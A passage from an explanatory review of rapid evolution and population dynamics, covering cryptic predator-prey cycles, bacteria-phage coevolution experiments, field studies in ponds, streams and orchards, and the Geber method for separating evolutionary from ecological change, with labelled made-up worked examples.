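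The rotifer data fit the calculated cycle length only loosely. In Jones and Ellner's simulations, ordinary cycles last 6 to 12 days and evolution-driven ones last 20 to 40. The observed cycle lengthened, as predicted, from 12 to 16.5 days, but a defence with very little trade-off should have produced a longer cycle.

The equations also leave out random births and deaths, which need to be included while a new defended type is rare, according to *Roadmap on biology in time varying environments*. Chance also matters for the predators, because their average number approaches zero as defence becomes less of a burden on the prey. In a real vessel, the predators could die out before that burden was small enough to hide the cycle completely.

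### How common are hidden cycles?

Yoshida and colleagues think the three conditions often hold in nature. Their evidence is that long-term population records often show cycles and that several studies found little or no cost of defence. Jones and colleagues likewise conclude that cryptic dynamics may be more common than biologists had expected.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Biologists can easily miss a small loss of fitness caused by a defence, so a species in which a study finds none may still meet the conditions for cryptic cycles. But a defence that truly causes no loss does not meet them, because vulnerable prey could never recover. This applies to one of Jones and Ellner's examples, in which tuberculosis bacteria became resistant to several drugs without losing fitness. Surveys of population records cannot settle the matter either, because prey in a cryptic cycle would appear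 stable in them.

The evidence for the same kind of compensation between species is better. In at least one freshwater system, heavier grazing changes which algal species are common while the total amount of algae stays fairly constant. Cryptic cycles within one species are harder to notice because the clones may look alike.

### Consequences for measuring interactions

Ecologists often judge how strongly two species interact by using records of their numbers to estimate how the growth rate of one changes with the abundance of the other. They have applied such methods to wolves and moose, tide-pool fish and lake plankton. A familiar example of linked cycles is that of the Canadian lynx and the snowshoe hare, which appears in fur-trapping records (Robinson 2007, *In “Cryptic” Population Dynamics, Absence of Evidence Is Not Evidence of Absence*). When two species cycle together, they are probably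 closely linked. Many ecologists also assumed that a predator whose prey does not fluctuate must depend on something else.

Cryptic cycles show that this reverse inference is unsafe. The algae were the rotifers' only food, yet the rotifers' growth rate was almost unrelated to the number of algae. An ecologist with the same records from a lake might leave the link out of the food web. If the cycle is only partly hidden, the records will show a relationship but won't reliably give its strength. Counting the prey types separately solves the problem, as it did for the bacteria, if researchers know which types to count.

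Press experiments, in which a researcher raises or lowers the number of predators, holds it there and observes the prey, have a different weakness. Yoshida and colleagues simulated such experiments with a model from Abrams and Matsuda. They compared a prey population of two types with one whose members all had the average traits. With two types, even a small change in predator numbers could let one type replace the other and greatly change the total number of prey. The final result depended on the direction of the change but not on its size.

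A made-up example shows why. Suppose vulnerable prey multiply at a rate of 1 per year and defended prey at 0.9, and each individual present lowers both rates by 0.001. Predators kill defended prey a tenth as often, and their attack rate halves when they have 500 vulnerable prey to eat, or the equivalent in defended prey. The two types start equally common, with a total of 889. The table gives the totals at which the prey settle:

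| Number of predators, held fixed | Two prey types | One type with average traits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 931 | 895 |
| 1% lower | 924 | 890 |
| 1% higher | 881 | 888 |
| 10% higher | 879 | 883 |

When predators are slightly scarcer, vulnerable prey become more common. Their greater numbers further lower the risk to each of them, and the vulnerable type takes over. In an undisturbed population, the extra food would produce more predators and stop the takeover, but the experimenter holds the number of predators fixed. A researcher who attributed the whole change in prey numbers to predation would therefore greatly overestimate the strength of the interaction.

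In a pulse experiment, the researcher changes the number of predators once and then leaves both populations alone. If predators and prey have similar generation times, predator numbers return towards normal before one prey type can replace the other. Yoshida and colleagues searched two models and found no case where prey evolution distorted the initial response by much more than a factor of two. But if predators live much longer than their prey, their numbers stay altered for many prey generations, and the pulse has the same effect as a press.

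An error of a factor of two is acceptable for distinguishing strong interactions from weak ones, but not for forecasting population sizes. The advice is also based only on simulations. An experimenter could test it by applying the same pulse to cultures with one algal clone and cultures with several, then comparing how far the algae initially decline.

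## Experiments in which bacteria and viruses both evolve

Evolution in the prey alone could explain the results of the rotifer and phage T4 experiments. If the predator or parasite can evolve too, it may overcome a new defence before the defence has much effect on population sizes, or its own evolution may add another delay. Biologists have studied this reciprocal evolution, called coevolution, most closely in bacteria and phages.

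### Why bacteria and phages

A phage can complete its life cycle in roughly the time a bacterium takes to divide, so both can evolve over a similar period. Their populations are large enough for useful mutations to appear often. In *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014) started each 6 ml culture with about 100 million bacteria and 100,000 phages. If one bacterium in ten million had a mutation for resistance, the culture would start with about ten resistant cells. Bacteria and phages also survive freezing, so researchers can thaw old samples and test them against opponents from earlier or later in the experiment.

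Some pairs of bacteria and phage stop coevolving. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* (Koskella and Brockhurst, 2014) reviews early work with *Escherichia coli* in which coevolution stopped after 0.5 to 1.5 cycles, where one cycle is a new resistance in the bacteria followed by a phage mutation that overcomes it. Each time, the bacteria evolved a resistance that the phage could not overcome. Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin argued that this happened because bacteria have many ways to alter the surface molecule that a phage attaches to, while the phage has few ways to respond.

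Researchers who wanted to study longer coevolution therefore needed a more evenly matched pair. The best-studied such pair is the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, strain SBW25, and the phage Φ2.

### The time-shift assay

A time-shift assay tests organisms from one date against opponents from the past, the same date and the future. Lopez Pascua and colleagues did this as follows:

1. They grew bacteria and phages together in twelve cultures, six rich in nutrients and six poor. Every 48 hours they moved 1% of each culture to fresh medium, for twelve transfers. The bacteria had to multiply a hundredfold each time to regain their numbers, which amounts to about 80 generations in 24 days.
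2. They froze a sample of each culture every two transfers.
3. From each of the six samples per culture, they isolated 20 bacterial clones and 20 phage clones.
4. They put a drop of each phage on a layer of each bacterial clone from the same culture. A clear spot after 24 hours meant that the phage could infect and kill those bacteria.
5. For each pair of dates, they calculated the share of the 400 combinations that led to infection.

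This took 14,400 tests per culture. The made-up infection rates below show what an arms race would look like in such data:

| | Bacteria from transfer 2 | Bacteria from transfer 6 | Bacteria from transfer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phages from transfer 2 | 60% | 25% | 5% |
| Phages from transfer 6 | 90% | 60% | 25% |
| Phages from transfer 10 | 98% | 90% | 60% |

In an arms race, bacteria evolve resistance to a growing range of phages, and phages evolve to infect a growing range of bacteria. Infection rates therefore fall from left to right, as the bacteria become more resistant, and rise from top to bottom, as the phages become more infective. At every date, phages infect 60% of the bacteria from their own time, so a researcher who tested only contemporaries would see no change. For a similar reason, *Why rapid, adaptive evolution matters for community dynamics* (Koch, Frickel and colleagues,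 2014) does not require a visible ecological effect in its definition of rapid evolution, since constant selection can maintain the status quo.

Under fluctuating selection, selection keeps favouring different types, but neither side keeps widening its range. The bacteria may specialise in resisting whichever phages are common at the time and lose their resistance to earlier ones. The middle row of the table might then read 70%, 30% and 70%. Alternatively, the number of phage types that the average bacterium resists may rise and fall, so that bacteria from transfer 6 resist most phages from any time and those from transfer 10 resist few.

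The average resistance of a sample can hide specialisation among its bacteria. If half the bacteria resist only past phages and the other half resist only future ones, the sample as a whole seems equally resistant to both. Lopez Pascua and colleagues therefore tested individual clones.

### How costs end an arms race

In 2002, Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey reported an arms race between *P. fluorescens* and the phage Φ2 in nutrient-rich medium. Both species kept evolving well beyond the point where coevolution had stopped in *E. coli*, and the bacteria remained resistant to phages from earlier in the experiment.

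Hall, Scanlan and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, found that the arms race between bacteria and phages slowed over time, while fluctuating selection continued and became relatively more important. They combined infection tests with the sequence of a gene for the phage's tail fibre, which affects which bacteria the phage can infect. Their explanation is that the broader resistance or infectivity becomes, the more it reduces fitness.

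A made-up example shows how selection for resistance can reverse when resistance slows growth. Suppose one bacterial strain resists both old and current phages, while another resists only current ones and grows faster by 0.10 per hour. If old phages kill the second strain at a rate of 0.15 per hour, the broadly resistant strain becomes more common. But as it spreads, old phages run out of hosts. Once they kill the second strain at only 0.02 per hour, that strain outgrows the first by 0.08 per hour, and the population loses its resistance to old phages. Those phages, or new mutants like them, can then spread again. If broad resistance reduced growth by only 0.01 per hour, the broadly resistant strain would still be spreading at the lower kill rate.

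Lopez Pascua and colleagues tested whether food supply affects this balance by giving half of their cultures ten times as much glycerol and protein extract as the others. Extra food could favour an arms race by easing competition, which would reduce the disadvantage of being resistant. It could also support more bacteria and phages, which would meet more often, making resistance more useful.

Five of the six nutrient-rich cultures showed the pattern of an arms race, compared with two of the six nutrient-poor ones. In three of the nutrient-poor cultures, resistance and infectivity both varied significantly over time but in no consistent direction. These results fit the hypothesis, but the sample is small. If the seven arms races had fallen at random among the twelve cultures, at least five would have been in the nutrient-rich group about 12% of the time.

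Lopez Pascua and colleagues also built a model in which hosts with broader resistance have fewer offspring, and parasites with a broader range infect each host less easily. Each mutant appears after the numbers of hosts and parasites have had time to settle, as in the invasion analysis described earlier, yet resistance and infectivity can still cycle indefinitely. Fluctuating selection alone is therefore not evidence that evolution is as fast as population change. Showing that also requires records of population size.

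### Coevolution in soil

In a test tube, bacteria have plenty of food and only one enemy. Gómez and Buckling (2011), in *Bacteria–Phage Antagonistic Coevolution in Soil*, instead put marked *P. fluorescens* and the phage Φ2 into soil with other microbes and later recovered them. The bacteria and phage still coevolved rapidly, but the bacteria were more resistant to phages from their own time than to past or future ones, which indicates fluctuating selection. According to Lopez Pascua and colleagues, broad resistance reduces bacterial growth much more in soil than in rich laboratory medium.

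In Waters's news report *Evolution outside the lab*, Buckling cautioned that even this soil was not completely natural. The team had sterilised it and put back only some of the common soil bacteria. In a real field, the bacteria would also face predatory protists and other phages.

Soil also differs from a shaken tube in that bacteria and phages meet only if they are close together. Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015), in *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, compared compost left undisturbed, compost stirred once a day, and a mixture of soil and water shaken continuously. Each treatment had six replicates with phages and six without. After nine days, they took 12 bacterial clones from each population and tested them against phages from the start, day 9 and day 14.

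| Treatment | Bacterial resistance | Phage infectivity | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmixed compost | Highest against phages of the same date | No significant trend | Fluctuating selection |
| Compost stirred daily | Highest against phages of the same date | No significant trend | Fluctuating selection |
| Shaken soil and water | Rose over time | Rose over time | Arms race |

Bacteria that had evolved without phages showed no detectable resistance, so resistance was a response to the phages and not to life in soil.

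Besides being mixed more, the shaken bottles contained much more water, and the experimenters moved half of each culture to fresh soil and water about every five days. Bacteria and phages also became denser with more mixing, which could have caused the arms race by itself. Gómez and colleagues tested part of this explanation by adding rich broth to compost. The bacteria became denser and more resistant, but selection still fluctuated, so a denser bacterial population was not enough to start an arms race. But phage density fell, so the experiment did not test whether a denser phage population would have been enough.

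Their simulations suggest that the type of coevolution depends on how often bacteria become infected. When phages rarely succeeded in infecting a cell they met, mixing moved the bacteria from fluctuating selection towards an arms race. When phages succeeded more often, an arms race occurred with or without mixing. This may also explain why nutrients favoured an arms race in the test tubes but not in the compost, where the added broth made phages scarcer.

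Buckling took part in all of these Φ2 experiments, which used the same bacterial strain. They show that one pair of species can coevolve either way, depending on its surroundings, but other pairs may respond differently to the same conditions.

### More than one enemy or competitor

Adding a second phage genotype can stop the arms race between *P. fluorescens* and the phage Φ2. In *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022) grew the bacteria with either of two Φ2 genotypes or with both. With one genotype, bacterial resistance and phage infectivity rose together. With both, the phages became more infective but the bacteria did not become more resistant in response, probably because no single mutation protected them from both phages.

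Other bacteria can have an even larger effect. *Bacteria–phage (co)evolution is constrained in a synthetic community across multiple bacteria–phage pairs* (2025) compares bacteria grown with only their phage to the same species grown in a mixed community. Of the species tested, only *Ochrobactrum* coexisted with its phage. When it grew without other bacteria, 54% of its isolates were resistant to the original phage by week two. In the community, resistance to that phage appeared only in week six, in 4% of isolates.

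The 54% figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 21 percentage points, but the difference is still large. The phage of the isolated *Ochrobactrum* became more infective over time, while the bacterium's resistance fell by week four and recovered by week six, so this was not a simple arms race either.

By contrast, Gómez and Buckling found rapid coevolution among other soil microbes, so competitors do not always prevent it. However, a bacterium's behaviour in a test tube is a poor guide to how fast it will evolve resistance in a community.

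### Cycles in which the predator peaks first

When predator and prey both evolve, their numbers can cycle in ways that prey evolution alone has not been shown to produce. In ordinary predator-prey cycles, predators peak a quarter of a cycle after their prey, and when prey defence evolves, the delay can grow to half a cycle. In 2014, Michael Cortez and Joshua Weitz used a model to show that coevolution can make predators peak before their prey. They found this order in records of cholera bacteria and their phages, mink and muskrats, and gyrfalcons and the ptarmigan they hunt. Cortez also cites an example from 1976 involving a cyanobacterium and a virus that infects it.

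At first sight, a reversed cycle seems to suggest that the prey are eating the predators. Van Velzen and Gaedke (2018), in *Reversed predator–prey cycles are driven by the amplitude of prey oscillations*, explain it with a quantity they call effective prey biomass, which measures how much the prey are worth to the predators:

effective prey biomass = N × (a/a₀) × (ε/ε₀)

- N is the actual prey biomass.
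- a is the predators' current attack rate, which depends on the traits of both species, and a₀ is its maximum.
- ε is the efficiency with which predators turn captured prey into new predator biomass, and ε₀ is its maximum. Efficiency falls if the predators evolve a costly means of attack, such as faster swimming.

In their simulations, predators always followed the effective prey biomass by a quarter of a cycle. This extends the earlier observation that rotifers follow the digestible algae, and it also covers changes in the predators. The timing of the whole cycle then depends on how far the effective prey biomass lags behind the actual biomass:

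| Delay from actual to effective prey peak | Delay from actual prey peak to predator peak | Type of cycle |
|---|---|---|
| None | A quarter of a cycle | Ordinary |
| A quarter of a cycle | Half a cycle | Out of phase |
| Half a cycle | Three quarters of a cycle | Reversed |

A predator population that peaks three quarters of a cycle after one prey peak also peaks a quarter of a cycle before the next. For this to happen, the prey population must provide the most usable food when it is smallest. Suppose prey biomass varies only between 95 and 105 units, while the share that predators can use falls from 80% at the low point to 20% at the high point. The usable biomass is then 76 units when prey are scarcest and 21 when they are most abundant. If prey biomass instead varied between 20 and 180 units, with the same change in usable share, the usable biomass would be 16 units at the low point and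 36 at the high point, so it would peak with the prey.

Van Velzen and Gaedke therefore predicted that reversed cycles should occur mainly when prey numbers vary little. They simulated 625 combinations of predator death rate and effectiveness of defence in each of two models of prey growth. Reversed cycles consistently appeared where prey numbers varied little, most commonly where predators were numerous enough to suppress the prey's peaks.

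A small change in traits was enough to alter the prey's value greatly, because the attack rate was:

a = a₀ / (1 + e^(θ(u − v)))

where u is the prey's defence, v is the predators' offence and θ is the effectiveness of defence. When u and v are equal, predators attack at half the maximum rate. If θ is 10 and defence moves ahead of offence by 0.3, the rate falls to about 5% of the maximum.

Earlier models had produced reversed cycles only when traits changed even faster than population sizes, with sudden shifts between extreme types. Van Velzen and Gaedke obtained them with gradual and relatively slow evolution, so reversed cycles do not require extremely fast evolution. Their trait equation uses the growth rate of the whole prey population, an approach that Yamamichi and colleagues criticised in other models. The resulting error is small here because predators spend little time handling prey.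 With the values in the simulations, the equation understates the benefit of defence by at most a fifth.

Ecologists can test the prediction with population records alone, by checking whether prey vary less in reversed cycles than in ordinary ones. But the order of the peaks is weaker evidence of which species is evolving, because prey evolution and coevolution can both produce out-of-phase cycles. To distinguish between the two, researchers need to measure the traits of both species.

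### An alga and its virus

In *Eco‐evolutionary dynamics in a coevolving host–virus system*, Frickel, Sieber and Becks (2016) grew the single-celled alga *Chlorella variabilis* in chemostats with PBCV-1, a giant virus that kills the cells it infects. Both reproduce asexually. The researchers tracked population sizes and traits together, using time-shift assays to measure the algae's resistance and the virus's infectivity.

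The algae and viruses began with an arms race in which resistant algae replaced susceptible ones, and then viruses that could infect the resistant algae spread. Both populations rose and fell as this happened. The arms race ended when algae evolved resistance to viruses from every point in the experiment, and population sizes then became steadier. These algae did not take over completely because resistance slowed their growth, so several types of algae remained in the population.

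In this sequence, evolution and ecological change affected each other. Viruses selected for resistant algae, resistance changed how many algae and viruses survived, and those numbers affected what could evolve next. For example, a virus population that has just crashed is less likely to produce a mutant that can infect the newly resistant algae.

The pattern was also repeatable across replicate cultures, where Frickel, Feulner and colleagues (2018), in *Population size changes and selection drive patterns of parallel evolution*, found that population sizes and traits changed in very similar ways. In a later experiment, three chemostats ran for about 100 days, or roughly 100 algal generations. The algae evolved resistance to a wider range of viruses three times, and the viruses evolved to infect a wider range of algae twice. Algae with general resistance had evolved by day 57 or day 75, and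 the populations again stabilised.

The arms race in this system ended much as it had in *E. coli*, with a host that the virus could not overcome. As in the phage T4 experiments, the virus could persist because some susceptible hosts remained. A third species can change this outcome. When the same research group added rotifers that ate the algae, the host and virus coevolved more slowly, and the virus had a negligible effect on population dynamics while all three species coexisted.

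### Which experiments measured the whole loop

Koch and colleagues distinguish full feedbacks from one-way effects, and by that standard most of the Φ2 experiments tested only one direction of the feedback. Lopez Pascua and colleagues showed that food supply affects how bacteria and phages coevolve, but they did not test whether the resulting resistance changed population sizes. Gómez and colleagues measured both resistance and densities in soil, but they averaged the densities over time before comparing treatments, so their analysis cannot show whether a rise in resistance led to a rise in bacterial numbers.

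The alga–virus experiment comes closer to showing a feedback because it recorded evolution and population changes over the same period and compared them with a mathematical model. A control without evolution is harder to arrange here than in the rotifer experiment, where the Cornell team could largely prevent evolution by starting with a single algal clone. The alga–virus experiment also started with one clone of each species, but new mutations soon produced resistant algae and more infective viruses. An experimenter could instead repeatedly replace the algae with an equal number of thawed ancestors, which would reset their traits without changing their population size.

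## Evidence from streams, ponds and orchards

An effect that is large in a chemostat could be small or absent in a pond. Outdoor experiments can check this, but most test only half of the feedback loop. Some expose a population to a new predator or competitor and look for evolution. Others compare how populations that have already diverged affect their surroundings. To demonstrate the full loop, researchers must also show that those effects change selection on the same population.

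### Water fleas revived from a pond

Dormant eggs of the water flea *Daphnia* can survive in sediment for decades, so researchers can hatch animals from different years and compare them side by side. In *Rapid evolution leads to differential population dynamics and top‐down control*, Goitom, Kilsdonk and colleagues (2017) did this with eggs from a shallow Belgian fish pond that dates from 1970. The pond had no fish until 1972. From 1976 to 1979 it received more than 250 kg of plankton-eating fish per hectare, and stocking then declined until it ended in 1993.

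In an earlier study, researchers hatched eggs from three periods (1970–72, 1976–79 and 1988–90) and found substantial changes in 13 of 14 traits. Genetic markers that selection does not affect differed little between the periods. Together, these results suggest that the original population adapted rather than being replaced by immigrants.

Goitom and colleagues then tested whether these changes had ecological effects. They set up 24 outdoor tanks of 200 litres and gave each one 144 young *Daphnia* from a single period, 12 from each of 12 clones. The clones had first spent two generations under identical conditions, to remove differences caused by their earlier environments. Each period had eight tanks, four of which also held a stickleback. The fish was kept in a cage that took up a third of the tank, which left the *Daphnia* a refuge. Over 70 days, they measured chlorophyll to estimate the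 amount of algae, and counted adult and juvenile *Daphnia*.

They expected the 1970–72 animals to be the most numerous and the best at controlling algae in tanks without fish, and the 1976–79 animals to do best with fish. The average levels supported only part of this:

| | Tanks without fish | Tanks with fish |
|---|---|---|
| Algae | More with *Daphnia* from 1988–90 than from 1970–72 | No significant difference |
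| Juvenile *Daphnia* | Both later populations differed from the 1970–72 population | No significant difference |
| Adult *Daphnia* | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Averages can miss differences in timing, so the team also tested whether records from tanks with the same population predicted a tank's dynamics better than records from other tanks. With this test, they found some differences between populations in the tanks with fish too. Further analysis suggested that, without fish, adults reduced the number of juveniles in the two later populations but had no detectable effect in the 1970–72 population. Evolution may therefore have changed how adults and juveniles compete, which a simple prediction based on defence against fish would miss.

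Goitom and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment with *Daphnia* from lakes where alewives, a plankton-eating fish, leave for the sea each autumn. As the experimenters had expected, these *Daphnia* multiplied faster and kept algae scarcer than *Daphnia* from lakes where alewives stay all year or are absent.

The Belgian study has good evidence that fish changed the *Daphnia* and that the evolved *Daphnia* had different effects on algae. But the algae had no influence on how many fish people put into the pond, just as the peppered moths had no influence on the soot. There could be a shorter feedback loop if *Daphnia* that graze differently alter their food supply and so alter selection on themselves. The tanks ran for four or five *Daphnia* generations, long enough for some clones to increase relative to others, but the researchers counted adults and juveniles, not clones.

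### Guppies and sticklebacks

Guppies in Trinidad have evolved different traits in streams with different levels of predation. According to Goitom and colleagues, experiments by Bassar and colleagues in 2010 showed that these populations reduce algae and plant growth by different amounts, which alters nutrient cycling.

A 2017 study tested the same half of the loop in natural streams. According to Scientific American's *How Warp-Speed Evolution Is Transforming Ecology*, the team moved guppies with different evolved traits between eight rivers and measured the forest canopy above the water. At some sites, a new kind of guppy changed the algae as much as a 20% increase in light did. This comparison puts the effect of an evolved difference on the same scale as that of an ordinary environmental one.

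The loop is complete only if guppies' effect on the stream changes how they evolve. Density could link the two. If guppies become crowded where predators are few, and crowding favours fish that breed later or eat different food, the resulting evolution would change the food supply again. David Reznick and colleagues have studied how guppy density affects the evolution of life-history traits, such as the age at which a fish first breeds.

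Rebecca Best and colleagues directly tested whether sticklebacks change their environment in ways that alter selection on later fish. They set up 50 outdoor tanks of 1,000 litres with sediment, plants, algae and invertebrates, and stocked each with adults from one of two genetically distinct lineages, from Lake Constance or Lake Geneva. After a few weeks they replaced the adults with laboratory-raised juveniles of both lineages and hybrids. Where the adults had eaten most of the prey of a certain size, juveniles with similar mouths went hungry, while those unlike the adults did better.

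This links an inherited trait to the food supply and the food supply to selection, which covers more of the feedback loop than the guppy transplants did. However, the differences between the lineages had already evolved in the lakes. The team would have needed at least another generation to see whether selection in the tanks changed the fish and whether those fish then changed the food.

### Aphids with and without evolution

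In 2011, Martin Turcotte and colleagues compared aphid populations that could evolve to populations that could not. The populations that could not evolve served as the same kind of control as the single-clone cultures in the Cornell experiments, and the comparison tests how evolution affects population size while evolution is happening. According to Scientific American, studies of aphids and water fleas have confirmed that rapid evolution can affect how fast a population grows.

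A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a population starts with 50 aphids from each of two clones, one growing at 0.2 per day and the other at 0.1. After 20 days, the faster clone makes up most of the population, which has reached about 3,100. That is 54% more than the roughly 2,000 it would have reached if the clones' shares had stayed equal and the population had grown at 0.15 per day.

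The measured effect of evolution depends on how researchers average the controls. In the example, single-clone populations that start with 100 aphids reach about 5,460 for one clone and 740 for the other. The average of these final sizes is also 3,100, so comparing with it would show no effect of evolution. Averaging the two growth rates instead gives the correct baseline of 2,000.

Even with the right baseline, such a comparison tests only whether evolution affects population size. Demonstrating a feedback also requires evidence that population density affects which clone has the advantage.

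### Flies in orchards

Vinegar flies produce a new generation about every two weeks, so several generations fit into one summer. In *Competitive history shapes rapid evolution in a seasonal climate*, Grainger, Rudman and colleagues (2021) kept replicate populations of *Drosophila melanogaster* on caged peach trees and exposed some of them to an invasive competitor, *Zaprionus indianus*. The exposed populations spent about six generations with the competitor in summer and three more after its removal (The Daily Evergreen, *Flies evolve in response to invasive species*). During the autumn, they evolved to be larger, lay fewer eggs and develop faster than the unexposed populations (climatechange.ie, *Rapid evolution may help species adapt to climate change and competition*).

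Competition therefore influenced how the flies later adapted to the cold, even though the competitor had gone. This is evidence that ecology affects evolution. A difference in body size or egg laying could in turn affect the number of flies, but the difference alone does not show that it did.

*Seasonal evolution and its effects on competition* (2026) provides evidence that evolution affects ecology. The researchers kept *D. melanogaster*, *D. hydei* and *Z. indianus* in outdoor cages through summer and autumn. They measured traits including body mass, egg laying and tolerance of heat, cold and starvation, and every trait evolved in all three species between every pair of sampling dates. They then made pairs of species compete and counted the adult offspring of each.

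In a greenhouse where all the flies had the same conditions, seasonal evolution could change a species' performance by more than 30%. The team also ran outdoor trials with both evolving flies and unchanged stock flies. In one of the three possible pairs of species, evolution affected performance over the summer seven times as strongly as the changing conditions did, though a high ratio can also mean that the conditions had little effect. The feedback loop was again incomplete, because the flies evolved in response to the changing season but could not affect it.

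The title of an August 2026 paper listed by Situational Intelligence, *Eco-evolutionary feedback reshapes competitive dynamics in an orchard fly system*, indicates that it addresses the missing connection. The paper examines whether evolution caused by competition is fast, consistent and strong enough to maintain the diversity of species. Evidence that competing flies evolve is not enough to answer this, since evolution could also help one species eliminate the other. Jonathan Levine of Princeton University, who took part in the 2021 experiment, has a grant for related work until August 2029. According to NSF's *Collaborative Research*, the project will measure how evolution affects which fly species wins and whether the species can coexist.

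### How fast traits change compared with numbers

In *How fast is fast?*, DeLong, Forbes and colleagues (2015) compared the speed of trait change with the speed of population change in 21 cases from 15 studies, most of them done in the field. The organisms ranged from algae to bighorn sheep and humans, and most of the traits were body measurements, such as beak depth in Darwin's finches. For each time step, the researchers calculated the proportional change per generation in the trait and in the population. If average body length rises by 2% in a generation while the population falls by 10%, for example, the ratio of trait change to population change is 0.2.

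The ratio averaged 0.25, with a standard error of 0.05, so traits changed about a quarter as fast as population sizes. The standard error implies a standard deviation of about 0.23 between cases, nearly as large as the average. The upper limit was about two-thirds. Population size changed faster than the trait in more than 82% of individual time steps, but in five steps the trait changed more than nine times as fast. A cryptic cycle would also produce high ratios, because the prey's traits change while their total number hardly changes.

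A fourfold difference is small for methods that rely on a separation of timescales. But the ratio has several weaknesses as a measure of evolution:

- By DeLong and colleagues' classification, the change was mainly genetic in only 12 of the 21 cases. It was plastic in six and of unknown origin in three.
- The ratio depends on the choice of trait. When an animal grows by 1% in length without changing shape, its volume grows by about 3%, so measuring volume would triple the ratio.
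- A small change in a trait can have a large ecological effect, as it did in van Velzen and Gaedke's model of prey defence.

DeLong and colleagues found no significant difference between laboratory and field studies, or between genetic and plastic change, but with only 21 cases this is weak evidence that no differences exist. They estimated that reliably testing for a difference between laboratory and field would require about 330 studies. They also found no tendency for traits to change faster in populations whose numbers changed faster.

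### Obstacles in the field

Weather can overwhelm an experiment, as it did in the Bahamas after Schoener's team moved predatory curly-tailed lizards onto small islands where brown anoles lived. The anoles declined in number and moved into the trees, and the spiders they normally eat increased. The team expected selection to favour shorter legs, which suit climbing. Then hurricanes in 2011 and 2012 devastated both lizard populations, and the surviving anoles had longer legs than before, possibly because longer legs helped them hold on to branches.

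Researchers also cannot assume that such a change is inherited. DeLong and colleagues list an earlier change in brown anoles' limbs as of unknown origin. Rearing animals under common conditions, as the *Daphnia* team did, is slow or impractical for many larger species.

Gene flow, the arrival of genes from other populations, can limit local adaptation. Suppose selection by fish makes the water fleas in one pond 0.01 mm shorter in each generation, and 20% of each generation arrives from ponds without fish. The difference between the ponds stops growing at 0.04 mm, because immigration then removes as much as selection adds. If only 2% of each generation were immigrants, the difference could reach 0.49 mm. Experiments in closed tanks exclude immigrants, so they can overestimate how far a natural population would evolve.

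The choice of species is probably the most serious obstacle to generalising. Biologists have studied Trinidadian guppies for decades because the fish evolve quickly in response to predators, and have already manipulated many of the rivers. DeLong and colleagues found some of their cases through reviews and special issues on eco-evolutionary dynamics, so even their average of 0.25 may be too high for a typical population.

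### How common are feedbacks outdoors?

Stephen Ellner, who took part in the Cornell experiments, told Scientific American that ecologists need to re-examine everything in their subject because evolution matters more than they had thought. One argument for this is that evolution often opposes environmental change, which hides its effect, so steady populations are weak evidence that evolution is unimportant. When cyanobacteria made the food in Lake Constance less nutritious, for instance, young *Daphnia* grew poorly at first, but their growth rate returned to normal after several generations of evolution.

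Andrew Hendry accepts that rapid evolution is widespread, but regards its effect on real ecosystems as an open question, because tank experiments are much easier to control than nature and may not represent it. Gregor Fussmann wants studies of species that are not already known for evolving quickly. Timothy Farkas moved green and striped stick insects onto bushes where many of them no longer matched their background, and found that the poorly camouflaged insects attracted birds, which also ate other insects. The experiment shows that an evolved trait can strongly affect a community, but Farkas says that observing a full cycle, from ecology to evolution and back, still has to be done.

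The outdoor evidence fits the more cautious view better. Several experiments show that evolved differences can affect algae, competitors or population growth, and others show that ecological change can cause evolution within a few generations. Few link both effects in one population, and a collection of favourable cases cannot show how common such feedbacks are. *Graphical Approach of the Interplay of Eco‐Evolutionary Dynamics and Coexistence*, a theoretical paper from 2026, still describes assessing the consequences of evolution for biodiversity as a central challenge. To estimate how common feedbacks are, ecologists would need to choose species without regard to how fast they are known to evolve, and publish the cases where preventing evolution made no difference.

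## Measuring how much of a change is due to evolution

DeLong and colleagues compared how fast traits and population sizes change, but did not measure how strongly the traits affect the populations. Other researchers include that effect by dividing an ecological change that has already happened, such as a fall in a population's growth rate, into a part due to evolution and a part due to other causes.

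### The Geber method

Hairston, Ellner and colleagues (2005), in *Rapid evolution and the convergence of ecological and evolutionary time*, introduced the best-known way to do this. Biologists call it the Geber method, after Monica Geber, a member of the team. It applies to any ecological quantity X, such as a population's growth rate, that depends on a trait z and an environmental factor e. If both change over time, the chain rule of calculus splits the rate of change of X in two:

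dX/dt = (∂X/∂z × dz/dt) + (∂X/∂e × de/dt)

The first term, the contribution of evolution, is the rate at which the trait changes multiplied by the trait's effect on X when the environment stays the same. The second term, the contribution of ecology, is the rate at which the environment changes multiplied by the environment's effect on X when the trait stays the same.

For example, suppose rotifers grow at a daily rate of X = 0.01 × z × N − 0.5, where z is the average food value of the algae, now 0.8, and N is their density in thousands of cells per millilitre, now 100. If the algae are increasing by 5 units a day, ecology raises the growth rate by 0.01 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.04 per day. If defended clones are also spreading and lowering the average food value by 0.01 a day, evolution lowers the growth rate by 0.01 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.01 per day. The growth rate therefore rises by 0.03 per day, and evolution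 contributes a quarter as much as ecology. In a cryptic cycle, where N hardly changes, almost all the change in rotifer growth would come from evolution.

### Comparing two dates

Biologists often have data from only two dates. They then need four values of X, one for each combination of the population's genetic state and the environment. In this made-up example, X is again the rotifers' daily growth rate. The first index is the date of the algae's genetic make-up, and the second is the date of the environment, which here means the density of algae.

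| | Density on date 1 | Density on date 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Algal clones of date 1 | X₁₁ = 0.50 | X₁₂ = 0.20 |
| Algal clones of date 2 | X₂₁ = 0.70 | X₂₂ = 0.45 |

Only X₁₁ and X₂₂ occurred in the culture. A researcher who has kept samples of the algae can measure the other two by growing rotifers on the old mixture of clones at the new density and on the new mixture at the old density. Otherwise, the researcher has to estimate them from a model of how X depends on the trait and the environment.

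The change in density lowers rotifer growth by 0.30 with the old clones and by 0.25 with the new ones. The contribution of ecology is the average of the two:

ecology = ½ × [(X₁₂ − X₁₁) + (X₂₂ − X₂₁)] = ½ × (−0.30 − 0.25) = −0.275

The change in clones raises growth by 0.20 at the old density and by 0.25 at the new one, so the contribution of evolution is:

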